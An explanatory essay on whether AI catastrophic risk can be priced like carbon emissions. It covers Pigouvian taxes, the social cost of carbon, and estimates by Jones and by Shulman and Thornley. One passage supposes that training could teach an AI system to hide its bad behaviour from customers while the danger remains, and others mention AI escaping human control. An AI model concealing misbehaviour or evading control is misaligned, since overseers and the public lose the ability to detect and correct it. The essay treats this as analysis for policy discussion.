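# Climate change as a model for AI risk: the externality argument and its limits

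## How economists price the harm from carbon emissions

Climate change is one of the main comparisons that economists, lawyers and writers on AI safety use to discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A power company that burns coal keeps the revenue from its electricity, while people all over the world, most of whom never bought any of it, live with the warmer climate. A company that builds a very capable AI system also keeps the revenue, while the public bears part of the risk that the system fails, is obtained by people who misuse it, or escapes human control. In the worst case, the result could be human extinction. Economists have spent a century studying harms that one party causes and others bear, and they have put a dollar figure on the harm from each tonne of carbon dioxide. Whether the same method could work for AI depends on what it requires.

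### Smoke, bricks and a tax

Economists call such a cost an externality. The term covers any cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and that the price does not reflect. The English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou gave the classic example in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Factory smoke in a large town dirties laundry, damages buildings and plants, and makes households pay for extra lighting. The townspeople, not the factory owner, bear these costs, so the owner has no reason to count them.

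In a simple example, a brickworks sells each load of bricks for $105. The first load costs $10 to make, the second $20, the third $30 and so on, because the owner pays more and more overtime. The smoke from each load does $30 of harm to the neighbours.

| Load | Cost to make | Owner's profit, no tax | Harm to neighbours | Net gain to everyone | Owner's profit, $30 tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | $60 | $45 | $30 | $15 | $15 |
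| 7th | $70 | $35 | $30 | $5 | $5 |
| 8th | $80 | $25 | $30 | –$5 | –$5 |
| 9th | $90 | $15 | $30 | –$15 | –$15 |
| 10th | $100 | $5 | $30 | –$25 | –$25 |

With no tax, the owner makes ten loads, since even the tenth brings in $5 more than it costs to make. The last three loads together earn the owner $45 but cost the neighbours $90, so the town would be better off without them. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others, which economists call the marginal harm. Once the owner has to pay the tax, here $30 a load, the profit on each load equals the net gain to everyone, and the owner stops at seven loads. The tax office can set the tax without knowing what bricks cost to make, as long as it knows how much harm the smoke does.

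With the tax, the owner still makes seven loads, because those bricks are worth more than the damage, and the neighbours still suffer $210 of harm. Taxing smoke rather than bricks gives the owner a reason to remove the smoke. Suppose a filter that removes all the smoke from a load costs $12. Under a smoke tax, the owner fits the filter, owes no tax and makes nine loads. Under a $30 tax on each load of bricks, the filter would save the owner no money, so nobody would buy one. Economists use the word abatement for anything that cuts the harmful quantity at a cost, including fitting the filter and making fewer bricks.

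In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) distinguish correcting harmful activity from two other aims of taxation, redistribution and funding regulators. A purely corrective tax can work while raising almost no revenue, as it does once the brickworks has installed its filter.

### The social cost of carbon

The $30 in the brickworks example was given, but economists have to calculate the figure for carbon dioxide. The social cost of carbon is the money value of all future harm done by emitting one more tonne, and calculating it takes four steps.

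The modeller begins with a projection of population, income and emissions, and then makes a second version with some extra carbon dioxide in one particular year. A climate model turns both versions into temperatures, and the gap between them is the warming that the extra carbon causes. A damage function, a formula that gives the loss to society for each level of warming, converts that gap into money, year by year. The last step is discounting, which shrinks future losses to their value today. In symbols, with a constant discount rate *r*:

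SCC = sum over future years *t* of [D(T + ΔT) – D(T)] / (1 + r)^t

T is the temperature in year *t* without the extra tonne, ΔT is the warming the tonne adds, and D is the damage function in dollars.

The shape of D matters because it determines how the harm from an extra tonne depends on earlier emissions. The best-known version comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize for this work. His DICE model makes the loss grow with the square of the warming. According to The Intercept's *When Idiot Savants Do Climate Economics*, a polemic against Nordhaus, he put the damage from 6°C of warming at 8.5 to 12.5 percent of world output. A quadratic curve through the lower figure gives a loss of about 2.1 percent at 3°C. On that curve, an extra tenth of a degree costs 0.05 percent of output when warming has reached 1°C above pre-industrial levels, and 0.14 percent when it has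 reached 3°C.

The economist Nicholas Stern finds it "profoundly implausible" that a damage estimate near 10 percent describes a world 6°C warmer, where he expects deaths on a huge scale and the migration of billions. Nordhaus told The Intercept that his critics had distorted his views and that he had long supported carbon pricing, with targets far more ambitious than current policies. Stern's objection is strongest at high temperatures, where economists have no observations to fit a curve to and where fat tails and tipping points could dominate the average. It is weaker against estimates of the harm one more tonne does in the next few decades, but it still applies, because a tonne emitted now will still be warming the planet if those temperatures arrive.

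For its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used three damage functions: one based on local data, one on country data, and one on a statistical summary of earlier studies. It ran the models many times with different randomly drawn values for the uncertain quantities, then averaged the results across the three functions. The central estimate was $190 for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, rising to $230 for a tonne emitted in 2030 and $310 for one emitted in 2050, all in 2020 dollars. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), Maureen Cropper, an economist who reviewed the draft, called it the state of the art in carrying out the four steps.

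The $190 estimate uses a discount rate that starts at 2 percent a year. Starting at 2.5 percent lowers the estimate to $120 a tonne, and starting at 1.5 percent raises it to $340. A difference of one percentage point nearly triples the estimate, with the climate science unchanged, because discounting compounds over a very long time. At a constant rate, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $226 today at 1.5 percent, $138 at 2 percent and $85 at 2.5 percent.

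EPA's staff took the rate from a formula that the mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

r = δ + η × g

Here δ is how much less people value a benefit merely because it comes later, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If δ is 0.2 percent, η is 1.2 and g is 1.5 percent, then *r* is 2 percent. The agency chose its values to match market interest rates, and let the rate fall over time because interest rates in the distant future are uncertain. The formula still contains a moral judgement about future people (δ) and a forecast of how rich they will be (g).

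Some of the losses are deaths, from heat for example, and modellers have to express them in dollars to add them to lost harvests. They usually use the value of a statistical life, the sum a society pays to prevent one expected death, which is around $10 million in US policy. It is not the price of any particular person's life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to escape a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists infer such amounts largely from the extra pay that workers want for dangerous jobs, so the evidence comes from small changes in small risks.

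The EPA thinks its own figure is probably too low. It left out most of the effects of changing rainfall, damage from extreme weather, the crossing of critical thresholds and ocean acidification, so these all count as zero in the total.

### What became of the US figure

The US government's estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide has changed with the presidency. The journalist Lisa Friedman reports that it was $42 under Barack Obama, less than $5 in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden. It fell under Trump mainly because his officials counted only harm inside the United States and discounted future harm more heavily.

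In January 2025, an executive order by President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had maintained the US government's common dollar estimate of the harm from carbon emissions. On 5 May 2025, Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, wrote in the memo *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (2025) that keeping a uniform estimate was no longer federal policy. He told agencies that still have to count emissions not to convert them into dollars unless they must, and he expected such cases to be "few to none". In February 2026 the administration repealed the climate standards for all vehicles, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026) reported. It also repealed the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which Carbon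 Brief's *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* describes as a precondition for such standards.

Clark's main argument was that the uncertainties are too great, and he listed eight, from the link between emissions and warming to the choice of discount rate. Several are real, as the spread from $120 to $340 shows. But an agency that leaves the climate out when it weighs a rule's costs and benefits in effect prices a tonne at zero, and zero is harder to defend than any figure in EPA's range. A federal appeals court made the same point in 2008, when it sent back a fuel economy rule because officials had put no value on cutting carbon. The court accepted that estimates varied widely but held that the value was "certainly not zero".

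### Carbon taxes and permits

A government can use the social cost of carbon to decide how much abatement is worth paying for. If a tonne of emissions does $190 of harm, a measure that avoids a tonne is worth paying for only if it costs less than $190. The government must still get emitters to take these measures, and it has two standard ways to do so.

A carbon tax is the brickworks tax applied to fuel. The government charges a fixed sum per tonne emitted and lets emitters decide how much to emit. If the tax is $33 per tonne, a plant that can avoid emitting a tonne for $15 will do so, while a plant that would have to spend $70 will pay the tax.

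Under cap and trade the government fixes the quantity and leaves the price to the market. It issues a fixed total of permits to emit, which holders may buy and sell. The plant with the $15 option cuts its emissions and sells its spare permits to the plant that would have to spend $70, so the cuts happen where they cost least, and no official has to find out where that is. (The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 when a fixed price works better than a fixed quantity.)

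The European Union runs one of the largest of these markets. Manufacturers, power companies and airlines there need one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit (Twidale, *Analysts lower EU carbon price forecasts for 2026, 2027*). Some industries get some of their permits free. In November 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to give out roughly 121 million more free permits by 2030 (The Brussels Times, *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*, 2026). The extra permits are for firms that might otherwise move production to countries with weaker rules, a problem known as carbon leakage.

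Carbon permit prices differ a lot by region. At the joint Québec and California auction on 18 November 2026, a permit for one tonne cost US$32.88, according to the Ministère de l'Environnement's *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction* (2026). Permits dated 2029 sold for US$33.32 at the same auction, so some companies are already paying for emissions three years away. European permits cost much more, at €83.12 in early September, according to S&P Global's report.

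The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) puts the world average carbon price at nearly $21 a tonne, across 87 taxes and permit schemes that cover just over 29 percent of greenhouse gas emissions. The table *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* gives a central estimate of $210 for the harm from a tonne emitted in 2025. Emitters who pay a carbon price therefore pay, on average, about a tenth of that estimate, and most of the world's emissions carry no direct price. Carbon is the best case economists have for pricing an externality, yet governments have mostly not charged the price the theory recommends.

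### What makes carbon suitable for a price

The shortfall is mainly political. The method itself suits carbon unusually well for six reasons, and anyone applying it to AI has to check whether each one also holds for AI.

1. There is a measurable substance. A power station's operator knows how much coal went into the furnace and how much carbon the coal contained, and an inspector can check both. Leaks of methane from pipes and wells are harder to track, but they too come in tonnes.

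2. A tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Ohio warms the planet as much as a tonne from Guangdong. One price can therefore apply to everybody, and permits can change hands without changing the damage. Pigou's smoke lacks this property, because a chimney upwind of a town does more harm than the same chimney on a moor.

3. Economists can estimate the harm at the margin. One tonne is a minute addition to a very large stock, and a model can compare the world with it and without it. The answers vary, but they are answers to a well-defined question, and records of past heat, harvests and deaths give the modellers something to work from.

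4. There are very many emitters. No regulator could learn the abatement costs of millions of factories, farms and drivers, and a price spares it the trouble. A permit market also needs plenty of buyers and sellers. And no single emitter's mistake can bring on the whole disaster.

5. Substitutes exist. Electricity from wind, sunlight or uranium runs the same refrigerator as electricity from coal, so a carbon price can drive out the carbon and leave people with the thing they wanted.

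6. There are decades in which to adjust the price. Warming builds up slowly, and a government that sets its tax too low can see the effects and raise it. The American estimate went from $42 to under $5 and then up to $190 within about a decade. Those errors, whichever of the figures were the errors, did damage that later governments could still partly make good.

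## The claim that AI risk is an unpriced cost like carbon, and who made it

Writers compare AI with climate change in different ways. Some make the economic argument that the people who cause a harm do not pay for it. Others draw on the politics, such as the way campaigners built support for clean energy over several decades. Others borrow only the rhetoric of early warnings and points of no return. The case for a carbon-style tax on AI rests on the economic argument, and writers can use the politics or the rhetoric without making that argument.

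### Posner's catastrophes

The comparison goes back at least to 2004, when Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Posner wanted governments to apply cost-benefit analysis to disasters that are very unlikely but could end civilisation. He discussed both global warming and "superintelligent robots" that might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", as Mises Daily quotes him.

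But Posner did not apply his method to the robots. In *The Big One* (2007), a long review of the book, Edward Parson reports that Posner quickly dismissed them because they were still decades of scientific advance away. The four risks Posner analysed were asteroid strikes, a runaway accident in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism.

Posner mainly used what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided the money spent each year on avoiding a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, which gives the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right. For example, he put spending on the asteroid threat at $4 million a year. A two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million a life. Spending so little would make sense only if such an asteroid hit about once in 750 million years. The estimated rate is about once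 in 250,000 years, so Posner concluded that governments should spend more.

Posner used a much lower value for human extinction, $50,000 a life. He counted the 6 billion people then alive and, arbitrarily, another 6 billion not yet born, for a total of $600 trillion. Jonathan Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, notes that the US government was then using $7 million a life for health rules, which would put the loss of the 6 billion living people alone at $42 quadrillion. Posner chose the low value to show that precautions were worth their cost even at that value.

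Parson found Posner's method of limited use because it can indicate that a government should do more about a risk, but not what it should do. If no available measure makes a disaster less likely, the right amount to spend on prevention is zero, however large the loss. Posner himself mostly stopped using the method when he proposed remedies. He suggested a tax on greenhouse gas emissions to push companies to develop cleaner energy, but gave no rate. For bioterrorism he argued for limits on research and civil liberties, which are very hard to value in dollars. Parson saw the same difficulty with particle accelerators, where the only evident way to limit the risk is to restrict the research. He doubted that anyone would decide whether to do that by calculation.

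Superintelligent machines are more like a particle accelerator or an engineered virus than a coal plant, because a few laboratories would build them and one accident might be enough to cause a disaster. According to Wiener, when people overuse a forest or a fishery, rising prices show that it is running out. The disasters Posner describes may come with no such signal, and Wiener calls them a "tragedy of the uncommons". So although Posner wrote about both climate change and dangerous machines, his book gives little support for taxing the machines like carbon.

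In *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2005) regretted that Posner had paid so little attention to AI, and guessed that he saw it as an engineering problem that better laws would not solve. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that the weakest point of the whole argument was that nobody knows how big these risks are. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, found that US agencies still largely left catastrophic risk out of their cost-benefit analysis, mainly because of their procedures rather than any limit of the method.

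Some years after Posner's book, the comparison appeared in a dispute between two climate economists. Martin Weitzman had argued that a small chance of climate catastrophe could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. William Nordhaus replied that the same reasoning would apply to many other unlikely disasters, and his list, which Econlib reproduces, includes "runaway computer systems" and "enslavement by advanced robots". Later writers on AI accepted this implication, which Nordhaus had raised as an objection.

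### From 2023 to 2026

The comparison became common in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a public issue. In May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in an interview carried by the South China Morning Post that AI might be "more urgent" than climate change. Most of the arguments that followed were about politics.

Steve Newman (2023), in *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, looked at how climate policy had advanced. In 1975, solar panels cost about 400 times as much as in 2023, and few people could imagine governments phasing out fossil fuels. Over the following decades, engineers made clean energy cheap while campaigners built organisations and got to know politicians. Newman wanted people worried about AI to do the same, with hopeful messages, small early victories and room for anyone concerned about any AI risk. He expected AI policy to be a patchwork like climate policy, rather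 than a neat economic solution. Carbon prices had been hard to enact and full of loopholes, and most of the progress on climate came from what he called an "ugly mishmash" of standards, subsidies and research grants.

Newman also listed differences between AI risk and climate change. Nobody can measure AI risk as objectively as thermometers measure warming. Clean energy can now be cheaper than coal, but he doubted that safe AI would ever be cheaper than unsafe AI. On the other hand, he thought AI safety would cost a trivial amount compared with rebuilding the world's energy system, and many AI researchers admit there is a problem, whereas for a long time few people in the oil industry did.

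One of Newman's readers thought climate activism was mostly an example of what to avoid. The reader pointed to Germany, which had given up nuclear power and gone on burning coal, and to decades of predicted catastrophes whose dates had passed. The reader credited the real progress to officials who quietly subsidised solar panels and left the rest to the market. That is too harsh on the campaigners, since somebody had to persuade governments to pay the subsidies. But the complaint about failed predictions also applies to anyone who predicts a date for an AI disaster.

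The economist James Miller focuses on the economics in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*. He starts with a noisy bakery and makes the problem harder one step at a time. The neighbours can negotiate with the owner, perhaps for free bread. If the bakery pollutes the air of a whole city, there are too many victims to negotiate, but the city government can step in. If the pollution spreads around the world, governments have to cooperate, which they do badly. If the harm also comes much later than the benefit, politicians have little reason to act. Miller puts climate change near this point and AI one step further, because people also disagree about whether the "pollution" is harmful at all.

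Miller suggests letting AI companies agree among themselves to slow down, rather than taxing them. Competition law normally forbids such agreements, and he admits that allowing them could make the companies dangerously powerful. A commenter objected that each company would have a large incentive to break the agreement.

Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute, once hosted Posner for a lecture on abrupt warming called *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*. In 2026 an article in the institute's magazine, Resources, called AI "climate change on steroids". Drawing on Weitzman, it argued that if even a small chance of catastrophe justifies strong climate policy, it also justifies safeguards on AI, and sooner, because the AI dangers could arrive within several years. Nordhaus had already extended Weitzman's reasoning to AI, but as an objection to it.

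The article's other three lessons came from the politics of energy:

- Developers of data centres should consult the towns where they build and bring them real benefits, as some solar companies do.
- If AI makes enormous profits, the government could tax them and put part of the money in a permanent fund, as Alaska and Norway do with oil revenue.
- Governments should plan for workers who lose their jobs, as they should for coal miners.

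These proposals may be sensible, but a town's complaints about a data centre and a laid-off accountant's lost wages are different problems from the risk of extinction. The article also included a warning from climate policy, where economists' best ideas, including carbon prices, were still "gathering dust" at the federal level.

Two other pieces from 2026 compared AI risk with climate change without using the economic argument. Isabel Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, noted that both debates have their "doomers" and their points of no return, and suspected that both mainly lack political will, not technical fixes. A climate campaigner, in *Notes from the other existential risk*, described mistakes that people in AI safety could avoid. Many people treated 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, so when 2024 became the first full year above it, campaigners had to explain that the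 fight was not over. Campaigners had also neglected adaptation, written China off too early, and expected a big enough disaster to force governments to act. The campaigner saw one advantage for AI, since it has a handful of leading companies while carbon has billions of emitters.

### The argument in four steps

None of these writers set the economic argument out in full. It has three premises and a conclusion:

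1. Building frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability so far reached, makes a catastrophe more likely.
2. Most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that caused it.
3. The company pays no price that reflects this loss.
4. So companies build more powerful models, and build them faster, than they would if they had to bear the whole loss.

The first premise is a claim about technology that economics cannot settle. A careful developer may even believe the opposite, that its models make the world safer, if a more careless rival would otherwise lead.

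The third premise needs a qualification. Companies do pay for some of the harm they cause, through lawsuits and lost customers, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion caused the death of everyone in the United States, about 330 million people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $3.3 quadrillion. Even if courts survived to hear the case, the company could pay only 0.015 percent of that. An article in Lawfare calls this the judgment-proof problem and gives it as one reason why leading AI companies spend too little on safety. Competition between the companies is another reason.

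Ordinary insurance would not fix this. An insurer could sell cover against the end of the world very cheaply, since nobody would be left to make a claim. In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Nate Soares concludes that a developer would have to pay people in advance for the risk to their lives. He doubts that any existing institution could run such a scheme, and wants governments to shut down AI development instead.

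The conclusion covers both a company building too many powerful models and a company spending too little on making each one safe. A brickworks owner can likewise make too many bricks or fit no filter. The conclusion also assumes that outsiders do not gain more from the extra models than they lose. If they do gain more, a faster pace could be worth the risk.

### Would the developers not die too?

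An obvious objection to the second premise is that developers already seem to have every reason to be careful. An oil executive can escape rising seas by buying a house on high ground, but an AI system that kills everyone would also kill the people who built it, along with their children and their investors.

They do have a reason, but it is far too small. Suppose a company of 5,000 people is deciding whether to build a model that would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 330 million Americans. Each person's expected loss is $1,000 if a life is valued at $10 million, the figure also used in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). Suppose also that the model would earn $1 billion, which the staff would share equally.

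| | The 5,000 staff | All 330 million Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.5 | 33,000 |
| Expected loss | $5 million | $330 billion |
| Earnings from the model | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Net result | +$995 million | –$329 billion |

Each employee gets $200,000 in return for an expected loss of $1,000, while everyone else bears the same expected loss and gets nothing. The staff bear about 0.0015 percent of the total expected loss, and their share is even smaller if the model also endangers people in other countries or future generations. Similarly, the owner of a coal plant lives on the same warming planet as everyone else, but that is no reason to think the owner will close the plant.

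The objection gets stronger as the risk rises. The $1 billion stops being worth it for the country as a whole once the chance of disaster is above 1 in 3.3 million, but the staff still gain until the chance reaches 1 in 50. Above that, their own interest should make them stop. Their real cut-off is probably lower, since the $10 million figure comes from very small risks and people usually want much more money to accept a large one.

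Yet some developers believe the risk is that high and carry on building. Miller attributes this to competition. If an engineer resigns, the company can hire somebody nearly as good, and a company that slows down loses its place to a rival. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 percent if every company continues, and 9.9 percent if one drops out. That 0.1 percentage point reduction is worth $10,000 to each employee of the company that drops out, but dropping out costs each of them $200,000. If all the companies stopped together and the risk disappeared, each employee would gain safety worth $1 million and be better off overall.

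Competition adds a problem that resembles carbon leakage but is more severe, because if a leading AI company stops, its rivals may take over nearly all of its work. One of Miller's commenters asked whether this excuses a chief executive, who controls far more than an engineer does. The excuse is weaker for the head of a leading company, because a company that is well ahead could delay the most dangerous systems by months by slowing down.

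Another objection concerns smaller failures. An AI system that falsifies accounts or deletes files harms the customer who bought it. The customer complains or leaves, so the developer has a reason to fix the fault. The second premise is largely false for such failures, because the loss falls on people who deal with the company. But customers pay only for the removal of faults they can see. If further training teaches a system to hide its bad behaviour, the complaints stop and sales recover, while the danger to everyone else remains. The externality argument is therefore strongest for harms that are hidden or too large for any company to pay for.

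### Developers who see no danger

A harder case is a developer who sincerely believes that the risk is close to zero. Suppose the true chance of disaster from the same project is still 1 in 10,000, but the chief executive thinks it is 1 in 10 billion. Suppose also that the chief executive cares about every American's life as much as their own. By their estimate, the expected loss to the whole country is only $330,000. The project earns $1 billion, so they go ahead.

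This chief executive already counts the harm to everyone, so private and public interests are aligned. The problem is a mistaken belief about the risk. Better ordinary incentives would not help, and neither would the threat of a lawsuit, because the chief executive does not expect a disaster to be sued for. Safety tests and independent research might help, since they could change the chief executive's estimate of the risk.

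A tax could still stop the project if the government based it on its own estimate of the risk. A coal company has to pay a carbon tax whether or not its owner believes in global warming. But the government has to judge the risk better than the company does. It usually can with carbon, because scientists outside the industry can work out the effect of a tonne of emissions. An AI developer, however, often knows more about its own model than any official does.

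Belief and incentive are hard to separate in practice, because people who would make a fortune from a project have a reason not to look hard for its dangers. Peter made a similar point in a review of Posner about scientists, who tend to dismiss worries that their own research could do harm. Companies also have a weak incentive to fund research into the risk. Such research is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it, so a company that pays for it gets only a small part of the value.

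Some developers fit neither description. The journalist Ezra Klein asked people in the industry why they would build AI if they thought it could lead to calamity, and found that many of them feel a responsibility to bring a new form of intelligence into the world. The climate writer Bill McKibben, in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, called this a "dumb answer from smart people". A tax might slow such developers down by making computers and staff harder to afford, but it would not change what they want.

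### Using the comparison in public

Campaigners like the comparison because most people already know the story of climate change. Scientists gave early warnings, companies had money at stake, and governments waited until the damage was plain and much harder to undo. McKibben, who has written about both dangers, told Scientific American that climate warnings were also called alarmist for years and, if anything, were too mild. Gulf Times' *How valid is the risk of extinction from AI* quotes him as saying in 2023 that, after the failure to heed those warnings, it would be smart to think AI through "before it's all a done deal". An article from The Ethics Centre argues that governments have done little about AI compared with climate. Forty years of work on climate have produced a scientific panel, a global treaty and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, while only a few underfunded institutes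 address the risk of losing control of AI.

The story shows why waiting for proof can be a mistake, but it doesn't show that the warnings about AI are right. Climate scientists could point to rising temperatures and well-understood physics, and some loud warnings about other technologies have turned out to be wrong.

The most practical objection is that climate change divides people by party, above all in the United States, where the official estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon has risen and fallen as the presidency changed parties. Some people in AI safety fear that conservatives who hear "it's like climate change" will immediately oppose AI regulation. They would rather compare AI with research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. That comparison is also economically closer in one respect, because a single laboratory can cause the whole disaster.

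The best-known public warning about AI does not mention climate change, although climate scientists were among those who signed it. The one-sentence statement, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, compares the risk of extinction from AI with "pandemics and nuclear war". An opinion column in the Pawtucket Times, *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong* (2023), criticized that comparison, pointing out that the United States was still unprepared for another pandemic and asking why anyone would tie a new cause to a political failure. It predicted that companies would soon be selling AI safety slogans on T-shirts, as happened with climate change.

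Other critics, such as Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), think that talk of extinction draws attention away from climate change and from the harm AI already does. An article in Undark adds that this focus suits AI companies, because they can respond to it with a few workshops and vague reports, which cost much less than dealing with lost jobs or environmental damage. The claim about attention is plausible where time or money is fixed, as in a parliament's calendar. It is less convincing about public concern in general, since people can worry about both extinction and climate change, as McKibben does. And companies would have little to gain from the externality argument, which implies that they should pay for the risk they create.

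Writers also disagree about tone. Newman thinks that gloom drives people away, and *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a campaigner, says that constant talk of doom left people in denial or feeling helpless. But Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, report that studies comparing hopeful and fearful messages have mixed results, and that in one often-cited study worry did more than hope to win support for climate policy. The evidence for staying cheerful is therefore weaker than its supporters suggest. Some polling supports the campaigner's other advice, to talk about things that affect people's own lives. In a survey by the AI company Anthropic, 64 percent of people were worried about losing jobs to AI and 27 percent about AI systems going rogue.

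One can make the economic argument without mentioning climate change. Soares addresses libertarians, who tend to distrust both environmental campaigns and government, with the example of a neighbour whose factory covers a child's home in lead dust. He expects even people who want almost no government to agree that the neighbour should pay for the damage.

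## Attempts to put a money value on AI risk

A tax on AI risk, like a carbon tax, would need a dollar figure for the harm. Economists have not yet estimated a social cost of AI comparable to the social cost of carbon. The closest they have come is asking how much a society should pay to make an AI catastrophe less likely.

### What one person would pay

The economist Charles Jones compares AI risk to the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4 percent of its output, mostly because people stayed at home, in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade or so at least that high, so Jones asks whether spending a similar share of output to reduce that risk would make sense.

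He admits that 4 percent was not necessarily the right amount for Covid, and the value of a statistical life gives him a firmer starting point. At $10 million a life, escaping a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000. That is more than US output per person, which is about $85,000 a year. Spread over ten or twenty years, the $100,000 comes to roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

This is the value of removing the whole risk, and real safety work would remove only part of it. Jones therefore builds a model in which one typical person divides their income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity either dies out or survives. Spending more on safety leaves less to enjoy now but gives a better chance of living out the rest of one's life. The best split is the one where the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar spent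 on consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into a product of three numbers:

s / (1 – s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, so the left side is safety spending relative to consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth.

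For effectiveness Jones guesses 0.01, which he thinks is low, and for the risk he takes 1 percent:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones calculated spending of about 1.8 percent of GDP, or $1,500 a year for each American. In January 2025 he called spending at least this much "likely optimal", and in March he softened that to "could be optimal". In slides from July, he got 1.8 percent again, using an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 percent. He had changed both guesses tenfold, in opposite directions, and there was no data to rule out either pair.

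### The full model and a problem with it

Jones then replaces the guess about effectiveness with a curve. In his baseline case the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything on safety. Money can remove at most half of that, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

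| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

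Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. In the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), he concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most cases.

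The 15.8 percent figure seems inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. In return, each person's chance of dying would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version counts all ten years of spending towards lowering the risk but only one year's spending as a cost, which seems to explain the gap.

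When costs and benefits are both counted over ten years, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline case yields about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The quick estimate of 1.8 percent holds if the spending lasts one year. If it lasts ten years, the estimate falls to about 0.18 percent a year.

Safety spending could still be worthwhile. Jones's baseline makes the very pessimistic assumption that spending a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, would cut the chance of extinction by only a quarter of a percentage point. At the top of the range he considers, the same sum would remove 99 percent of the removable risk, and the corrected answer would be about 2 percent of GDP a year. The result depends most on how much each dollar reduces the risk, and this is the number with the least evidence behind it.

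### A package of precautions

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley begin with a list of things a government could buy. It includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new germs, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They also expect it to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their case then runs as follows:

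1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
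4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package's benefits exceed its cost even when every assumption is unfavorable to it. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more realistic. With a cut of that size, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

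They deliberately leave people not yet born out of the calculation. An argument that gives great weight to all future people would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny cuts in risk, and they expect voters to reject such an argument.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley defend by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that all fit the present evidence. The package has to prevent a catastrophe in only one in 1,000 of them. That sounds modest for the whole package, but most of the money is for pandemics, and AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. On the cautious assumptions above, the AI part would pay for itself if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

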